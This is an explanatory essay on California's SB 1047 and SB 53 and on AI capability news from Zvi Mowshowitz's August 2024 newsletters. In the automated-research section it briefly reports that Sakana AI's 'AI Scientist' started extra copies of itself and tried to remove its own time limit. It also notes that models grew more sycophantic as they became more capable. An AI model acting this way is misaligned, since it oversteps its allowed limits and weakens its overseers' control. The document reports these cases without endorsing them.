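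Other opponents did misdescribe the bill. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged Newsom to veto it because it demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". Neither description fits the reasonable care standard the bill had adopted by then. The Chamber also complained about the know-your-customer rule and the shutdown requirement, which were still in the bill.

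This shows that false claims circulated, but not that a16z coordinated them or that the people repeating them knew they were false. Some opponents had clearly read the amendments. The coalition letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) credited supporters with making changes in good faith, but rejected the bill because it regulated how companies develop models.

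Mowshowitz had stronger evidence of pressure on people who disagreed. After Anthropic's letter, one widely read post called for a boycott of the company. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, warned that Anthropic's customers would notice how "decelerationist" it was, which Mowshowitz read as a threat to its business. Even Brian Chau, an opponent of the bill, said the hostility made him uncomfortable.

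### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). Nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted no, and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. Wicks and Speaker Robert Rivas supported the bill, although Lofgren and Eshoo had asked Rivas to stop it.

Press reports from that evening give a different count. LAist's *California’s big AI regulation bill* reported 41 votes to 9, and Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*, also reported 41 in favour. The reporters were probably using an early count, since a bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-seat Assembly and members can add their votes later in the day.

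The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments on 29 August by 30 votes to 9 (FastDemocracy, 2024). Only one senator had voted against the bill in May. The August amendments had made it milder, but the campaign against it had grown much larger over the summer.

In *AI #79*, published the same day, Mowshowitz wrote that the decision was up to Newsom and put the chances of his signing the bill at about even. He had said all he wanted to say about the bill and hoped to write much less about it.

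### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power. He said smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.

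Newsom accepted much of the case for a law. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, provided it relied on evidence. Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that AI risk was a federal matter, an argument Newsom had declined to adopt.

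Mowshowitz did not believe the governor's explanation. Weeks earlier Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and now he was complaining that it did not cover small developers. He would surely have been even less likely to sign a bill that did. Mowshowitz thought the real reasons were a mix of concern for the industry, lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions. He had found only one person, Dean Ball, who took even part of the message at face value.

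Newsom could consistently object both that the bill put too much weight on large models and that it missed dangerous small ones. But he offered no evidence that small models posed a comparable risk of mass casualties, and he did not say he would have signed a broader bill.

Mowshowitz cared more about what would replace SB 1047. He expected Newsom to regulate particular uses of AI, which he considered the worst option for everyone. A capable general model can do almost anything its users ask, and once its weights are public, nobody can enforce a list of forbidden uses. Ordinary businesses would also face a growing list of rules about what their chatbots must and must not do, as he thought was happening in the European Union. Ball feared the same outcome.

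Mowshowitz's argument made the vetoed bill sound less demanding than it was. He wrote that a developer would be "in the clear" once its model was safe to release. But the developer would still have had to pay for yearly audits and report safety incidents, and it could have been liable if the model later contributed to a disaster.

### SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to help design a better approach, led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist with an AI startup; Tino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Mowshowitz saw Li's involvement as a sign that a16z had got its way. The emphasis on transparency in the group's June 2025 report shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Anthropic endorsed this bill outright, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after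 the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None |
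| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Know-your-customer rule | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees generally | Mainly protects staff who work on the most serious risks |
| Fines | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, but only after harm or imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

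SB 53 is close to the parts of SB 1047 that Anthropic had liked best. Companies must publish a plan and follow it, and the state can fine them for breaking it even if no one has been hurt. The 15-day deadline is also the one Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. The fines are much smaller, however. A first violation involving a $200 million model could have cost its developer $20 million under SB 1047, but costs at most $1 million under SB 53. The new law also doesn't require the plan to be good.

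SB 53 makes it harder to take Newsom's veto message literally. He had objected to a law that covered only the largest models, but then signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and a revenue test that exempts smaller companies from most of its requirements. He probably objected more to how heavy the duties were than to which models were covered. Mowshowitz's forecast was not very accurate. California did adopt rules for particular uses of AI, including a 2025 law on companion chatbots, but its main law on catastrophic risk still applies to the developers of frontier models.

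SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

In August 2024 Mowshowitz called SB 1047 the best light-touch bill "we are ever going to get". Thirteen months later California passed SB 53, a lighter bill that kept the public safety plans he had considered SB 1047's most useful addition to existing law. His claim was wrong if it meant that no other acceptable bill would come along. He could still argue that SB 1047 was the better bill, because under SB 53 a company can publish a weak plan, follow it fully and owe the state no penalty if the plan fails.

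## What the August issues reported about AI capabilities

SB 1047 would have covered only models larger than any that existed in August 2024, so the case for it depended partly on how quickly AI would improve. Mowshowitz's issues that month reported a striking result in mathematics and many new products, but no model clearly a generation ahead of GPT-4.

### Mathematics

Issue #75 took its subtitle, "Math Is Easier", from a result Google DeepMind had announced the week before. Its AI had solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary school students. It scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

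DeepMind used two systems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and the more general AlphaProof for other problems. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* explains that in AlphaProof, a language model proposed the next steps of a proof and a program called Lean checked them. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on its own variations of the contest problems.

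The mathematician Timothy Gowers pointed out that people had translated the problems into symbolic form for the AI, and that the AI had taken longer than human contestants are allowed. He also wanted to know how the computation needed would grow on harder problems. If it grew exponentially, success at the olympiad would not lead quickly to success in research.

Mowshowitz expected the time to fall quickly. Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, and he thought the same systems would have won gold with most years' mix of problems. He expected DeepMind to nearly saturate the benchmark once it had a system for combinatorics, which he jokingly called "AlphaCombo". A benchmark is saturated when scores are too close to the maximum for it to be informative. He accepted that olympiad problems follow familiar patterns and that real mathematics is harder, but predicted that AI would probably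 reach the next level too, "then the one after that".

### New models and prices

*AI #77* covered xAI's new model, Grok-2. An early version had competed under a false name in the LMSYS Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. xAI said it was beating Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. Mowshowitz did not entirely trust xAI but believed the numbers. He concluded that a small team with enough chips could now build a solid "4-level" model, his term for one about as capable as GPT-4.

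Grok's image generator got more attention, because at first it made pictures of real politicians that other services would have blocked. Mowshowitz was not very worried. He thought a shortage of fakes had never limited misinformation, since most people who want it are happy with crude versions.

The same issue reported that OpenAI had put a new version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT and taken a week to admit it, without explaining what had changed. The new version led the Arena by 17 points, which on the Elo scale means voters would prefer it to the runner-up only about 52 percent of the time. Mowshowitz thought it was probably an improvement, but saw none of the excitement he would have expected from its scores. He had already written in #75 that the Arena was becoming less useful as the top models bunched together.

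Some of the more useful news was for programmers. *AI #76* reported that OpenAI could now guarantee that a model's output would fit a format they chose. A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to each possible token and then picking one. OpenAI's software sets the probability of any token the format doesn't allow to zero. Other programs can therefore read the output, though its content can still be wrong.

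Mowshowitz reported in #77 that Anthropic had introduced prompt caching, which makes it cheaper to send a model the same long text repeatedly. The first call costs slightly more than usual because Anthropic has to store the text. On later calls, the stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, as long as each call comes within five minutes of the last.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude 3.5 Sonnet two questions about a 100,000-token document. Claude's price was $3 per million input tokens, so reading the document normally costs $0.30 each time. If the surcharge for storing it is 25 percent, the costs are:

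| | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| First call | $0.30 | $0.375 |
| Second call | $0.30 | $0.03 |
| Total | $0.60 | $0.405 |

The programmer saves about a third, not counting the questions and answers, which cost the same either way. If there is no second question, the programmer wastes the 7.5-cent surcharge for caching. With that surcharge, caching saves money on average if at least 28 percent of first questions lead to a second. This supports Mowshowitz's advice to use caching for anything that often has follow-ups.

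### Testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 but did not publish its system card until 8 August, when ChatGPT was already running a newer version. A system card describes a model's risks and how the company tested for them. OpenAI said it was sharing the card in line with its voluntary commitments to the White House, and Mowshowitz took this as an admission that the company had broken those commitments for almost three months.

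He was more concerned that tests might have come after the model's release, too late to inform the decision to release it. The card included evaluations by outside groups, and he suspected that OpenAI had been waiting for them before publishing it. David Manheim asked whether OpenAI had done any of the testing before May, which was unclear from the card.

Mowshowitz didn't think the delay had put anyone in danger. He agreed with OpenAI that GPT-4o's voice features created no catastrophic risk and that the model was weak at hacking. He was less comfortable with the biology results. OpenAI said the model fell below its threshold for medium risk, but its charts showed that people did noticeably better on questions about biological threats with the model's help. He called this "not a negative result", though he thought the samples were probably too small. The late card mattered mainly as a precedent,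 because a company that gets used to publishing test results after release may do the same with a dangerous model.

One of the outside groups was METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can carry out tasks by themselves. *AI #78* quoted METR's summary of its GPT-4o tests. METR connected the model to simple software that let it act as an agent, and gave it 77 tasks from 30 families, including software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. Some would take a person a few minutes and others several hours. GPT-4o did about as well as people who had 30 minutes for each task, though METR warned that the margin of error was large. It did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

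METR then examined about 150 of GPT-4o's failures. The model sometimes gave up abruptly, produced nonsense or drew conclusions that its earlier reasoning didn't support. METR judged that general improvements, such as further training or better agent software, could plausibly fix about half of the failures. To test this, its researchers manually corrected only the sudden unsupported conclusions in ten failed attempts, and four of the ten then succeeded.

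Ten attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, and METR had chosen an error it expected to be easy to fix. But the experiment shows why a poor test result is weak evidence that a model is safe. Someone could later make the same model perform much better without training a new one from scratch.

Many AI safety benchmarks mostly measured general ability, according to a study in #76 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues. They combined standard ability tests into a single score and checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with it. About half of the benchmarks failed to measure progress in safety. A company could therefore make a model smarter and report that it had become safer.

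Mowshowitz thought some of these problems would disappear as models improved. For example, a smarter model should have fewer misconceptions. But more capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy and of knowledge useful for weapons, and he expected those problems to keep getting harder.

### Automated research

In #77 Mowshowitz also discussed the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that was meant to do machine-learning research from start to finish. It sometimes did things its designers had not intended, such as starting extra copies of itself and trying to remove a time limit.

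That week Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was saying that large language models could not invent anything or solve problems they had not been trained on. He was promoting a study whose press release said that AI posed no existential threat to humanity. Mowshowitz pointed out that the researchers had tested only old or small models, including GPT-2 from 2019. Their experiments could not show what a much stronger model could do. He thought the AI Scientist was one of many practical demonstrations that LeCun's claims were false.

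A study in #76 suggested that AI could play a more modest role in research by predicting experimental results. GPT-4's predictions for 70 social science survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual results, and 0.90 for the unpublished experiments, whose results it could not have read during training. Mowshowitz concluded that researchers mostly didn't need to run the surveys. That goes too far, because a correlation of 0.90 still leaves about a fifth of the variation unexplained, and surprising results are often the most valuable. His better suggestion was that researchers could try several wordings of a question on the model to see how much the wording affects the answers.

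### Why was there no 5-level model?

By mid-August, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all caught up with GPT-4, but nobody had gone far beyond it. Mowshowitz rated the best models at about 4.2, on a scale where a 5-level model would be a full generation better than GPT-4. He was bothered that so many companies had stopped at nearly the same place, though he did not find it strange that a 5-level model had not appeared yet.

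The simplest explanation was that too little time had passed. Mowshowitz counted about three years between full generations, and only half of that had gone by. In #78 he quoted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, as saying that people working on frontier models expected a generation to take 1.5 to 2 years and saw no sign of scaling slowing down soon. On this view, OpenAI had arrived first and the others had caught up on schedule.

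Mowshowitz also considered a plateau. Perhaps standard methods with more computing power could produce a 4-level model but nothing much better until somebody found an important new algorithm, which would explain why very different companies had ended up so close together. Another explanation was that customers seemed to want models that were faster, cheaper and somewhat smarter, and companies were giving them that. GPT-4o mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens, compared with $5 for GPT-4o.

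Hendrycks proposed a third theory in #78. Nvidia, which made most of the chips used to train AI, could not meet demand. He thought Nvidia had limited OpenAI's supply and favoured other customers because each new competitor to OpenAI was worth billions of dollars in sales. As a result, nobody had yet been able to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, SB 1047's compute threshold.

Mowshowitz thought this "would explain a lot". Nvidia was clearly charging less than the market would bear, so it had to choose who got the chips. If many companies had enough for a 4-level model and none had enough for a 5-level one, their models would be similar. But Hendrycks's evidence fits an ordinary shortage just as well, with Nvidia dividing scarce chips among its big customers to keep them happy and not to slow OpenAI down.

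In #76, Mowshowitz reported Mark Zuckerberg's plan to train Llama 4 with ten times as much computing as Llama 3, or about 3.8 × 10^26 operations. Mowshowitz found this unambitious and expected the model to be well behind GPT-5.

According to Mowshowitz's summary in #78, the research group Epoch AI's median projection for the largest training run in 2030 was 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times what GPT-4 had used. That would be as big a jump as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and would require training compute to grow almost fourfold every year from 2023. Epoch expected the main limits to be electric power and chip manufacturing rather than data. Mowshowitz wrote that nobody would have a right to be surprised if that much compute, together with five more years of improvements in algorithms, were enough for AI that matched or exceeded human abilities.

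### How the forecasts turned out

AI won gold at the next olympiad, in July 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, in Scientific American, called the medals unofficial, but the IMO's president confirmed DeepMind's score of 35 out of 42 in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

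Gowers's complaints about translation and time no longer applied to OpenAI's result. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the company said its model had read the official problems, written its proofs in ordinary language and worked within the contestants' two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Mowshowitz had been right about the medal, but he had expected it to take a special system for each type of problem, and OpenAI used a general reasoning model.

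The benchmark was not quite saturated in 2025, because neither company solved the sixth problem, which was again in combinatorics. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* reported that only six of the 630 human contestants got full marks on that problem, and that the best of the older models tested on the same exam averaged 13 points. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* added that the five solved problems were all much easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved in 2024.

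But the gap between the experimental models and the rest soon closed. In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said basically every frontier model had won gold on the latest IMO. He and his interviewers then discussed open research problems that AI had helped solve, so Mowshowitz's prediction about the next level was also right.

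The plateau did not last. Two weeks after the last August issue, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. GPT-5 followed in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4, although a prediction market quoted in *AI #75* had put the chance of a 2024 release at 60 percent. In February 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #155* that the frontier had "once again" advanced, after Anthropic and OpenAI released major upgrades in the same week.

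His advice to "give it time" was therefore sound. The plateau theory may also have been partly right, since he had said that progress might have to wait for a new method, and training models to reason was a new method. Hendrycks's theory about Nvidia is harder to judge, because an ordinary chip shortage would also have eased with time.
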